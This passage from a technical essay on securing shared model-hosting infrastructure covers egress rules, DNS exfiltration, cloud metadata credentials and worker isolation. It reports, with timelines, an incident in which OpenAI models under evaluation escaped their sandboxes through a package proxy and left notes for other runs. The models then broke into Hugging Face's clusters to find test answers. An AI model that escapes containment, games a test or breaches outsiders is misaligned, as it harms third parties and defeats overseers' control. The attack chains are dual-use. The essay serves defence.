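| Model to kubelet on its own node | Network policy can't block it | The kubelet must demand a login |
| Model to another container in its pod | Network policy can't block it | Traffic stays inside the pod |
| Ping to any address | Depends on the plugin | Kubernetes leaves this undefined |

The API server has two entries to test because clusters often replace an internal service address with another address in outbound traffic, and Kubernetes doesn't specify whether address-range rules apply before or after the replacement.

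### Controlling outbound traffic

Larch's rules block the internet completely, but many customers need some access to it. Rules for that access can't use pod and namespace labels to identify the destinations, because those belong to other companies. Internal rules protect a platform's other tenants and services, while outbound rules limit where stolen data can go and keep attackers from using the platform against outsiders. In the OpenAI incident, the models broke into part of the production systems of one such outsider, Hugging Face.

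The simplest outbound rule is a list of permitted addresses. It works with any plugin and suits a partner with a few fixed addresses. But large online services change their addresses often, as AWS points out, and operators who can't keep up tend to allow very broad ranges. One address may also serve many unrelated websites.

Administrators can avoid maintaining lists of addresses by writing rules with domain names. According to Google Cloud, its platform looks up the permitted names and keeps the list of allowed addresses current. The standard Kubernetes format supports names only in rules that allow traffic, so the administrator has to add a general deny rule behind them. Because these rules still work by allowing traffic to an address, they also allow traffic to anything else hosted there.

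An outbound proxy gives finer control. The pod may connect only to the proxy, which checks the requested domain name, looks up the address itself and makes the outside connection. The proxy can also record who contacted what. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an Amazon article, describes a related setup in which a managed firewall filters an AI agent's traffic by domain. However, some software ignores proxy settings, and the proxy becomes another component shared by every tenant.

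A private endpoint connects a private network to one cloud service without using the public internet. AWS requires customers of its agent service to set up these endpoints if their network has no internet access. A platform whose pods need only cloud storage can use a private endpoint instead of an internet connection.

#### Bridges that remain

Large cloud storage services keep many customers' files under one domain, and an attacker can open an account there. If a network rule allows the whole domain, customer code can upload stolen data to the attacker's account. A private endpoint has the same weakness unless the provider restricts it to named storage buckets. Larch avoids the problem by running its own store, which accepts only the tenant's credential and doesn't forward requests elsewhere.

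Websites that run programs for their users are even harder to allow safely. In an unrelated experiment in May 2026, two months before the main incident, OpenAI's models had web access through a cache. They used other people's leaked Hugging Face passwords to place a small relay on its Spaces service, then sent requests to other sites through the relay.

A package proxy keeps copies of software from public registries so that sandboxes can install packages without contacting the internet. To do this, it must accept requests from the sandbox and fetch from outside, so it connects the two. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory as its proxy. Models first got online through a flaw in Artifactory on May 26, and by late June they had used another flaw to gain administrator rights.

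OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on July 5. It also removed a password that many workloads shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that models could send. The hacking tests resumed on July 7. Within about two days, the models had found a different, previously unknown flaw and regained internet access. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine unknown flaws in versions that customers run themselves, and has patched them all.

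The proxy also connected sandboxes to each other. Models used the shared password to leave notes in the proxy for models in other test runs, and did not need to exploit a flaw to do so. On a hosting platform, the same arrangement could let one tenant pass data to another or plant a package for others to install.

Patching the flaws was necessary but not enough. A package proxy for customer code should be read-only, use a separate credential for each tenant, and hold packages that the provider has already fetched. If it must fetch on demand, a rule outside the proxy should limit it to the registries it copies. That rule would probably have made the flaws much less useful, since a hijacked proxy could have contacted only those registries. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service when a task needs it. It is also isolating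 or replacing the services that those workloads can still contact.

### Restricting name resolution

A default deny on outbound traffic also blocks DNS lookups, so most platforms add an exception for the cluster's own DNS service. The examples from Google and AWS do so for every pod. The DNS service usually forwards lookups it can't resolve to servers outside the cluster, and a lookup for a domain eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. That server's reply then travels back to the pod. A pod can therefore send data out in its lookups and receive instructions in the replies, even if it can't connect to any outside address.

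Two disclosures in March 2026 concerned services that run code for AI assistants in supposedly closed sandboxes. One involved the Sandbox mode of Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which Amazon had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that the sandbox could still look up public domain names, which was enough for two-way communication. An attacker could have extracted any stored data that the customer had permitted the sandbox to read. Each sandbox ran in a Firecracker virtual machine, which BeyondTrust praised, but the virtual machine's isolation did not block the DNS channel.

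BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and Amazon reproduced it three days later. Amazon deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" and that name lookups were on so that the sandbox could reach Amazon's storage service, S3. It also said that customers who wanted complete isolation should choose another mode, which connects the sandbox to their own private network. In mid-April 2026, about a month after BeyondTrust published, Amazon closed the channel. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as offering "limited external network access".

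Mariusz Gebala, who wrote a cloud-auditing tool, found in April that the recommended alternative, private-network mode, still resolved external domain names unless the customer added a DNS firewall.

The second case was ChatGPT's code execution environment. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an outbound path that could have leaked users' messages and uploaded files, again through DNS. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem and had fully deployed a fix on February 20. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

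BeyondTrust and Check Point both sell security products, but Amazon reproduced the problem BeyondTrust reported, and OpenAI acknowledged the one Check Point reported. A buyer who reads that a sandbox is "offline" should ask whether it can resolve public DNS names.

The fix is a resolver that answers only for approved names and forwards no other queries, plus a rule that blocks all other resolvers. Larch's tenant resolver answers for only one name, the model store's. It also hides the names of other tenants' services, which the cluster's ordinary DNS service would reveal. A DNS firewall can enforce a longer list, but it controls only lookups. AWS's *Network architecture* warns that in a sample design, code that already has an IP address can still connect to it directly. The platform therefore needs to restrict both lookups and connections.

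### Offering graded access

Strict outbound rules break legitimate work. A training job may install packages when it starts and download a dataset from a university's website. A model may call an outside search service while answering. OpenAI said after the incident that its tighter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but it gave no figures. It's hard to say in general how many workloads a closed network would break.

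Customer containers need much less network access if their packages and data are fetched in advance. Customers can install packages when they build the image, and a provider-run loader can copy datasets into the tenant's storage before the customer's code starts.

Webhooks, which notify a customer's web address when a result is ready, can come from the provider's own service instead of the model's pod. That service connects to whatever address a customer supplies, so it needs its own protection. It should refuse internal addresses and public-looking names that resolve to them, and it should also run where it can't reach internal services.

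Some workloads will still need the internet while they run, and providers usually offer them a choice of modes. Amazon's code interpreter has three. Sandbox mode reaches S3, Public mode reaches the whole internet, and the private-network mode reaches what the customer configures. Amazon leaves the choice to the customer, who mostly bears the risk. OpenAI's new rules go by the risk of the workload instead. A shared hosting platform needs some of both, because a customer's choice can affect the neighbours. Larch might offer these grades:

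| Grade | What the pod can reach | Suitable for | Extra conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | Tenant resolver and model store | Most inference | None |
| Listed | Also named domains, through a proxy | Models that call a known outside service | Provider refuses domains where anyone can store files or run programs |
| Open | Public internet | Research and some training jobs | A node with no other tenants, traffic limits and connection logs |

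Network rules should block traffic by default, because customers will notice and ask when they need more access but have no reason to complain when they have too much.

"Open" outbound access must still exclude the provider's internal network. The obvious way to allow internet access in a NetworkPolicy is to permit all addresses, which can include the private ones that internal services use. A policy can exclude those addresses, but another policy can still allow them. On Larch, an Admin rule denies the private ranges before any rule allows the rest.

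An existing platform can't close its network all at once without breaking customers' models, but it can first record outbound connections for a few weeks and use the results to suggest a grade for each customer. The standard NetworkPolicy format has no logging, but Google's platform can log every connection that a policy allows or denies, and Amazon's sample design includes an observation mode for its DNS firewall. Somebody has to review the recorded destinations before approving them, because otherwise the list of permitted traffic would include the connections of any attacker already inside.

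## Keeping cloud credentials away from customer code

Larch's network rules block the metadata service and everything else that isn't on the allowlist. An attacker who reaches one of the other blocked destinations usually still has to find a weakness in it, but the metadata service can return working credentials in response to an ordinary request.

### How a network path becomes authority

A node needs permissions in the provider's cloud account. On EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, it needs them to join the cluster, attach network interfaces and pull container images. AWS gives the node an identity, called a role, and the metadata service supplies temporary credentials for that role, so engineers don't have to copy long-lived keys onto every node. The metadata service requires no password because its address works only from the node itself.

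That is reasonable for a machine that runs one company's software. But a pod's requests to the service also come from the node, so a customer's container can obtain the node's credentials without exploiting a flaw or escaping.

On EKS, the cluster also accepts the node's cloud role as a Kubernetes identity. Anyone with the role's credentials can get a 15-minute token, renew it, and talk to the API server as the node. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a node is allowed to read the secrets of every pod assigned to it. The kubelet needs these secrets to start the pods, but on a shared node they belong to several tenants.

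### Hugging Face's Inference API

Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try out models on the company's machines. In research published in April 2024, Wiz altered a copy of GPT-2 to run the researchers' commands when it loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. The researchers then sent the model a request, which gave them control of a container on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

The Wiz researchers obtained the node's role because their pod could query the node's metadata service. They also needed the cluster's name to get a Kubernetes token. They tried to guess it and failed, but by default the role could list machines in the cloud account, and a tag on the nodes contained the name. With the token, they listed the cluster's pods and read secrets associated with their own pod. Wiz says these secrets made lateral movement within the cluster possible.

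It is less clear how far the researchers went. Wiz first wrote that secrets in shared environments "may often lead to cross-tenant access", but later said in a summary that the researchers had gained such access to models, Spaces and datasets. The published steps end at the secrets, so they are stronger evidence that the boundary failed than that the researchers reached other customers' data.

Wiz, which reported the flaws, recommended requiring version 2 of AWS's metadata service, with a hop limit that stops pods from reaching it. Hugging Face replied that it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit" and had further segmented the areas where models run. It also adopted Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and checking cloud settings.

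Much of Hugging Face's reply is about pickle files, which only provided the initial access. The company didn't say whether it had stopped pods from querying the metadata service.

Neither company reported that anyone else had used this route or the separate registry flaw that Wiz found on the machines that build Spaces. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models was a real attack, which Fortune (2026) described as apparently among the first by autonomous AI.

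### The hop limit

In version 1 of AWS's metadata service, a program sends a request and gets an answer. Version 2, introduced in 2019, requires the program to open a session first. The service replies with a secret token that the program must include in every later request.

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how the hop limit restricts this reply. Every internet packet carries a counter called time to live. Each machine that forwards the packet subtracts 1 from the counter and discards the packet if the counter reaches 0. The counter typically starts at 64, but for packets that carry the token it starts at the hop limit, which the operator can set to any value from 1 to 64.

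With a limit of 1, a program running directly on the node gets the token because the reply doesn't have to be forwarded. A pod normally has its own network namespace, so the node's kernel must forward the reply to it. Forwarding lowers the counter to 0, so the kernel discards the packet, and the pod can't request credentials without the token. With a limit of 2, the counter is still 1 after forwarding, and the token arrives.

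The limit affects only the reply that contains the token. Version 1 doesn't use tokens, so a limit of 1 doesn't protect the credentials while version 1 is still on. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns against requiring version 2 without lowering the limit to 1.

| Setting | Hop limit of 1 | Hop limit of 2 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 allowed | Pods can use version 1 | Pods can use either version |
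| Version 2 required | Ordinary pods can't get credentials | Pods can use version 2 |

AWS designed the limit for machines accidentally configured as open routers or firewalls. The limit also blocked containers that had a legitimate use for the metadata service, so AWS raised it to 2 on new managed EKS node groups, according to its *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020).

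A hop limit of 1 doesn't stop a pod on the host network from reading instance metadata, because the reply reaches the pod without being forwarded. Network policies usually don't apply to these pods either. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* recommends keeping untrusted pods off the host network. The hop limit also doesn't help after a container escape, because the attacker's code then runs on the node.

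For ordinary pods, a network rule is a good second layer because it blocks both versions of the metadata service and still works if somebody raises the hop limit. The rule should cover IPv4 and IPv6, since the service can have an IPv6 address as well as its usual IPv4 one. Turning the service off would be simpler, but AWS advises against that on EKS because some of the node's own software needs it.

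### Current defaults

Whether a new cluster is open depends on the cloud and on how the provider creates the nodes.

| Setup | Can an ordinary pod get the node's credentials by default? |
| --- | --- |
| EKS managed nodes with Amazon Linux 2023, no launch template | No, the hop limit is 1 |
| The same, with a custom machine image in a launch template | Yes, the hop limit is 2 |
| EKS Auto Mode | No, and customers can't change the limit |
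| Azure Kubernetes Service | Yes |
| Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) with Google's metadata server | No |
| GKE without it | Yes |

A launch template is a saved set of options for starting machines. The values in the first two rows come from AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023* and differ only because of how the customer supplied the image. In Auto Mode, AWS manages the nodes. It also removed nine permissions from their standard policy, according to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*. These nodes no longer need the permission to list machines, through which Wiz learned the cluster's name.

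AWS gives conflicting advice on the hop limit. *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, a general guide to its virtual machines, recommends a limit of 2 for machines that host containers. A provider who follows this advice on shared nodes removes the protection that AWS recommends for EKS.

A provider can set an account-wide default metadata hop limit of 1, but a launch template overrides it and running machines keep their old value, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. A policy that forbids higher limits is therefore safer.

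On Azure, a provider has to opt in to protection. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes a built-in block, but as of May 2026 it was a preview not intended for production. It also doesn't work on clusters with the Azure Machine Learning extension. Microsoft separately recommends blocking the metadata address with a network policy in every user namespace.

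Google instead runs a metadata server on every node to intercept workloads' requests for credentials, according to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*. New node groups use this server by default, according to the benchmark text that Tenable reproduces. But the security company Trend Micro reproduces a warning that pods have full access to the node's metadata if the setting is unspecified, so an auditor should check every node group. Pods on the host network are an exception here too.

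Older GKE clusters may still use a feature called metadata concealment. Despite its name, it does not restrict access to the node's service account, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata*.

### An identity for each workload

Blocking the metadata service breaks workloads that use the node's role, for instance to read a model from cloud storage. The replacement is to give each workload its own cloud identity. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* describes how this works with EKS Pod Identity, which AWS launched in 2023:

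1. The provider links a Kubernetes service account to a cloud role.
2. When a pod starts under that account, EKS gives it a signed token that identifies it.
3. AWS's software in the pod sends the token to an agent on the node.
4. The agent exchanges the token for temporary credentials for the role.

An older method, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA), has the pod exchange the token with AWS directly.

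Neither method removes the node's role. AWS's software in the pod tries the pod's own identity first, but hostile code can get the node's credentials from the metadata service instead. The provider therefore needs to block pods' access to the metadata service as well as set up the new identities.

#### Limiting a token to one tenant

Giving each workload its own role limits the damage from a stolen token only if the role's permissions are narrow. If every tenant's role can read the whole storage bucket, a stolen token still exposes every tenant's data there.

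The most direct solution is to give each tenant its own role, which gives access only to that tenant's folder and can be used only by that tenant's service account. Larch would need 300 roles. Pod Identity also allows tenants to share one role because, unlike IRSA, it labels the credentials with the pod's cluster, namespace and service account. A storage rule can limit access to the folder that matches those labels. The shared role is easier to maintain, but one mistake in its rule could expose all 300 tenants, much like an error in Larch's configuration template.

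The rule has to check the cluster, the namespace and the service account. AWS points out that service account names are unique only within a namespace, and namespace names only within a cluster. Without the cluster check, a pod in a test cluster could match a rule meant for production. The same risk exists with Google's clusters, because all clusters in a project share one pool of identities. If several tenants share a namespace, the provider must also prevent customers from choosing their pod's service account.

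Short lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use a copied credential after losing access to the pod. Since Kubernetes 1.24, the standard service account token lasts an hour by default. Earlier versions created a long-lived token for every service account. But hostile code still running in the pod can keep requesting new tokens, so expiry doesn't make up for broad permissions.

#### Doing without a cloud identity

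Many customer containers don't need a cloud identity. On Larch, the model sends its tenant's credential to the model store, and only the store communicates with the cloud. A platform can also use a pre-signed link, which lets its holder perform one operation on one file for a limited time. AWS uses these links to collect logs from Auto Mode nodes, so the nodes' role needs no storage permissions for this.

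Most models don't call the Kubernetes API either. AWS recommends turning off the Kubernetes token that pods otherwise receive automatically.

### A node with 20 tenants

Suppose a platform has 300 tenants on 15 nodes, with 20 tenants per node. Each tenant has one pod, two Kubernetes secrets, and a folder in a shared storage bucket. All container images are in one registry.

In the first design, pods read their models with the node's role. Any tenant's pod may run on any node, so that role must be able to read the entire bucket. In the second design, each pod has a role that can read only its own folder, and the node's role can no longer read the bucket. The third design also blocks access to the metadata service. The table shows what hostile code in one container can read.

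| Other tenants' data | Node-wide role | Per-workload roles, metadata service open | Per-workload roles, metadata service blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the bucket | 299 tenants | None | None |
| Kubernetes secrets | 38, from 19 tenants | 38, from 19 tenants | None |
| Container images | 299 tenants | 299 tenants | None |

The second design protects the bucket but leaves much else exposed, because the node still has to pull images and read its pods' secrets. Those secrets may contain keys to storage that tenants keep elsewhere.

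The 19 tenants are also only those sharing one node with the attacker. An attacker who restarts the pod may land on a different node and read the secrets there. If Kubernetes picked nodes at random, the attacker would need about 50 starts on average to visit all 15 nodes (15 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15)).

If the attacker escapes onto the node, blocking the metadata service no longer helps. A node-wide role lets the attacker read the models of all 299 other tenants, while per-workload roles reduce that to 19 because the attacker can use only the identities of the pods on that node. The node's role can still pull every tenant's images, so the registry needs a separate fix.

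### Vertex AI's service agents

On a managed service, the cloud company often chooses the identity that customer code runs under. In 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reported two cases where the identity Google chose on Vertex AI gave customer code too much access.

The first involved custom training jobs. They ran as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that a service can work in a customer's project. Unit 42 submitted a job with its own container and obtained the agent's credentials from the metadata service. The agent could read, write and delete all the storage buckets in the project and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A user who only had permission to create training jobs could therefore access all of that data.

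In the second, Unit 42 deployed a malicious model for predictions. It ran under an account whose read-only access was enough to download every deployed model in the project. The downloads included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model, even though Google had disabled the export button for those models in its web console.

In this case, Google's platform already linked Kubernetes identities to cloud accounts. The link worked, but the linked account had access to every deployment in the project.

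Unit 42 took only its own test project's models and didn't show access to another customer's data. But if a company's data scientist deployed a hostile model from a public website, the model's author could take the company's other models. The researchers also downloaded some of Google's internal container images. Unit 42 says Google fixed both problems but doesn't describe the fixes.

Broad defaults remained elsewhere on the platform. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found the same training agent on clusters that run Ray, a tool for spreading work across machines. A user with the Viewer role could open a root shell on the cluster's main machine and take the agent's token. The token's limited scope blocked identity management but still allowed reading and writing in storage and BigQuery. Google told the researchers that the service was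 "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar problem in Vertex AI's service for hosting AI agents. The default identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download Google's private container images. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers attach their own service account. It also confirmed that the identity could not alter the production images. Altering them might have allowed an attack on other customers.

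### Who is responsible for a broad default

Wiz described the open metadata service at Hugging Face as a common "misconfiguration (/ insecure default)". A misconfiguration would be the fault of Hugging Face, as the AWS customer, and an insecure default would be AWS's.

Cloud companies can reasonably argue that customers should set permissions because they know what their code needs. Narrower defaults can also break existing work. For example, AWS's standard policy for its EKS storage driver covers every disk volume and snapshot in the account, partly because some customers import volumes that the driver didn't create. AWS now offers two narrower policies, but customers who import volumes must first tag them by hand, or the driver reports an error.

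However, customers rarely look at an identity they didn't create, and they can't always narrow its permissions. Unit 42 found that the default token for hosted agents had very broad scopes that customers couldn't edit, though it couldn't reach customers' email and documents because it lacked other required permissions. Google clarified its documentation only after Unit 42's report, so earlier customers had less guidance.

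It is probably fairest to hold the cloud company responsible for what an identity can do by default, and the customer responsible for any access they add. "Working as intended" is then a poor answer for a Viewer role that leads to root access and the ability to change data. A cloud company can tighten new setups without forcing every existing customer to change at once, as AWS did with its newer EKS defaults.

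A model-hosting company is both a cloud customer and a provider to its own tenants. Those tenants can't inspect or change the cloud role assigned to the company's nodes, so the company is responsible to them for any problem with that role, even one caused by a cloud default. Before running customer code, the company should start a pod with no identity configured and check which credentials the pod can obtain and what they give access to.

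## Securing the workers that build images and process uploads

That check should also cover machines that don't serve models. A hosting platform needs workers to turn Dockerfiles into images, convert uploaded datasets to a standard format and generate the previews on its web pages. These workers handle customers' input, but engineers tend to treat them as the provider's own machines because the provider wrote the software on them.

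These workers also need more access than a model does. On Larch, a model needs only a name resolver and the model store. An image builder has to download packages from the internet and write to the registry. A dataset converter reads many customers' files and records its results in a database. A provider can therefore confine its serving containers well and still run workers alongside them that have internet access and a database password.

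Image builders run customer code by design. Converters and preview generators are only supposed to read data, so they run customer code only if their software has a flaw. This makes them easier to overlook when listing where hostile code might run.

### The build machines behind Hugging Face Spaces

In 2024, Wiz researchers tested Spaces with a Dockerfile that started their own code when the finished application ran. They found the running application "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code into the build commands, and it ran on one of Hugging Face's build machines.

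That machine was connected to an internal registry, where the builder stored the pieces of each finished image. The registry also held other customers' images, and Wiz found that the build machine could download and overwrite all of them. An attacker could have copied another customer's application or replaced it with one that ran the attacker's code. Wiz doesn't report changing anyone's image, and it worked with Hugging Face on the fix.

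A firewall between the builder and the registry would have stopped legitimate builds too, although Wiz calls this a network isolation issue. The registry needed a way to identify which customer each build belonged to. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting access to them. The limits are essential because if all builders share a password, the registry still can't distinguish one customer's build from another's.

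### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Two years later, a set of OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems through a dataset worker, apparently looking for the solutions to their test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, made between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This count includes two days of preparation on other companies' systems before the models entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. The company cut off their access on July 13.

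#### From a dataset to a worker

A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration that specifies where its data is. Software called a loader, which runs in production pods, uses this configuration to find the data. The models uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in the loader.

One flaw involved HDF5, a scientific data format that lets a file store its contents in a second file. The models' datasets pointed to files on the worker, and the loader returned the contents of those files as data. An allowlist had blocked the models' earlier attempts to make the worker fetch forbidden web addresses, but it didn't apply to local files. According to Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, the models obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included AWS keys and a database password (*Every credential was a read*, 2026).

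The other flaw let the models run code. Where the loader should have accepted only a number, it also accepted a template (text containing instructions to evaluate) and ran any Python code in it.

Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code, but the HDF5 flaw only let attackers read files. Delinea considers it the more instructive of the two. There is a good case for that view, because a provider can control which passwords are on the machine that opens the files, even though it can't find every bug in every file format.

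#### From a worker to several clusters

On July 11, the models read the worker's Kubernetes token at 10:10 UTC and had administrator rights on several clusters about twelve and a half hours later. After reading the token, they obtained the node's credentials from the metadata service, as Wiz had done at the Inference API in 2024. They then used the node's identity to request tokens for a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods.

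The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the models created a privileged pod with the node's file system attached, which gave them root on the node. They then ran pods on eleven nodes and configured the pods to come back if deleted.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the models read the cluster's stored secrets. One secret contained 136 keys, one of which gave access to an internal connector that Hugging Face used to reach its clusters. The connector had the same credential for every cluster, with unrestricted rights. At 22:43, the models used that credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second, and they reached most of the others that accepted it.

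| What the models did | What allowed it | Hugging Face's repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read files and ran code on a worker | Two flaws in the loader | Closed both |
| Found passwords in the worker's environment | Long-lived credentials stored there | Replaced them and moved more workloads to identities of their own |
| Obtained the node's credentials | Pods could query the metadata service | Blocked this for all workloads |
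| Took over a node | A storage driver could create pods anywhere, and no admission policy rejected a privileged one | Stricter admission controls |
| Became administrator of several clusters | One connector credential worked on all of them | Shut the connector down to rebuild it |

The missing admission policy is a serious fault, and the evidence for it is good. Delinea lists it among the faults Hugging Face reported about itself, and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) concludes that no admission control stopped the privileged pod. Both rely on Hugging Face's timeline, so neither independently confirms the fault, but a company has little reason to invent one like this. Hugging Face's first disclosure also mentioned stricter admission controls among the repairs.

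A policy against privileged pods needs careful exceptions, because storage drivers usually run as privileged pods. If the provider exempts the whole Kubernetes namespace where the driver runs, an intruder who can create pods there can make them privileged. The driver's permission to create pods was therefore a separate fault that needed its own fix.

The open metadata service is harder to excuse, because Wiz had told Hugging Face in 2024 to keep pods from reaching it. Wiz had found the problem on the machines that run models. Hugging Face may have fixed those and overlooked the dataset workers, but this isn't clear from either company's account.

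#### The network key

Another of the 136 keys was for Tailscale, whose software connects a company's machines in a private network. Hugging Face used this key to add machines that run automated tests of its software to its network. The key was reusable, which let the models copy it to machines outside the company and add 181 devices to the network over several days. Each device had the same access as a test machine.

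Tailscale said on July 31 that nobody had exploited a flaw in its product, but that it should still have been able to prevent the intrusion. A firewall at the network's edge does little against a stolen key like this, because the private network treats every enrolled device as internal.

Tailscale argues that the key was unnecessary. A test machine can instead ask its cloud provider for a short-lived signed token that proves its identity, and Tailscale can check the token before letting the machine in. An intruder on a dataset worker would then have had no key to copy, though an intruder who took over a test machine could still request tokens.

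For services that accept only a long-lived password, Tailscale suggests a proxy that adds the password to each request, so the client never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy but acknowledges that most of its customers haven't looked at this kind of product yet. Another remedy is a vault that issues short-lived credentials, which Tailscale says takes a lot of work to maintain.

#### What the models reached

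The only customer content Hugging Face says the models accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. The models also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published packages and container images were clean.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating those five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion. The models also read an internal database and gained write access to a small set of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from the database, but that finding covers only the logs it reviewed. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside investigators published in September, adds that the models searched the company's Slack messages.

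Some controls worked. The models opened a pull request, a proposed code change, to reach the system that builds and tests Hugging Face's software, but a policy on what that system may execute blocked them. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. A private connection and a list of permitted addresses kept the models from reaching the main production database. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which relies on the two companies' first statements, reports that the models reached "Hugging Face's production database". According to the later timeline, they read a smaller database behind the dataset server.

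The damage was probably limited in part because the models were only searching for test solutions. An intruder with administrator rights on several clusters might have taken far more if they had been looking for customers' private models.

In the cleanup, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters that the models had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea attributes the scale of the cleanup to credentials that many systems shared and that didn't expire, which made it impossible to prove which systems an intruder had not reached.

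### Ordinary faults or a faster attacker

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a major failure of security operations rather than a demonstration of what AI can do. His argument is mostly about OpenAI's systems, but much of what happened at Hugging Face fits it. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had described the route from the metadata service to a privileged pod three years earlier, in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service*. After the initial break-in, the models mostly used valid credentials and permissions that Hugging Face had granted.

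Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that AI agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. Delinea argues that each weakness was survivable alone, and that the hard part of an attack used to be finding a sequence that connects several of them.

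The number of actions is weak evidence of skill, since an ordinary scanning program can send thousands of requests in a minute. The models showed more skill by combining a loader flaw, a storage driver's permissions and a shared connector credential in half a day, without a person directing each step. A skilled human team could probably have done the same, but such teams are scarce and have to choose their targets. Still, this was one unusual test with some of the models' safeguards turned off, so it can't show how often such attacks will happen.

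The SANS Internet Storm Center takes a middle position, that the techniques were mundane and the autonomy was new. That seems right, and it means the two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The repairs are the same whether the attacker is a person or a model, but a provider can't safely put them off for as long when it's a model. Hugging Face's timeline makes a similar point: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An engineer might once have left a broad permission in place because an attacker would need three other weaknesses to use it, but that is much riskier when the attacker can try thousands of combinations in a weekend.

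SemiAnalysis's single-mistake test would probably have exposed this chain if someone had thought to apply it to a dataset worker. The chain runs from the loader through the node, the stored secrets and the connector to several clusters, and it requires no second software flaw.

### The Vertex AI upload flaw

An attacker can also interfere with an upload before any worker opens it. When a customer uploads a model with Google's Python library for Vertex AI, the library first copies the files to a storage bucket, where a Google service account later reads them. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in how versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library chose that bucket.

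If the customer didn't name a bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create a bucket with that name first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and then uploaded the customer's model to the outsider's bucket.

In Unit 42's tests, about 2.5 seconds passed before Google's service account read the file, and an automated program needed 1.4 seconds to replace it. The replacement was a pickle file, which ran the researchers' code when the customer deployed the model. The code obtained credentials that allowed it to read other models deployed in the same Google-run project and list the names of the customer's BigQuery tables.

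The attack worked only if the default bucket for that region didn't exist yet. But it needed no access to the customer's account, and the customer would have seen nothing unusual. Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it top priority. On March 31, Google added a random string to the bucket's name, and on April 15 it added an ownership check in version 1.148.0. Customers install the affected software themselves, so they have to upgrade to get the fix.

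The library could also send Google a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The service could then reject any file that didn't match, wherever it was stored. The library would have to send the hash separately from the file, or an attacker could replace both.

### Designing a worker for hostile input

These cases suggest that any worker that opens customers' files should be used for only one job, hold no long-lived secrets, and be able to write only that job's output.

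#### One disposable worker per job

If a worker handles one customer's job and then another's, a hostile job can leave something behind for the next. The provider should start a fresh worker for each job, set a time limit and delete the worker afterwards. The worker then holds no other customer's data while a hostile job runs, and the job can't stay there until another customer's data arrives.

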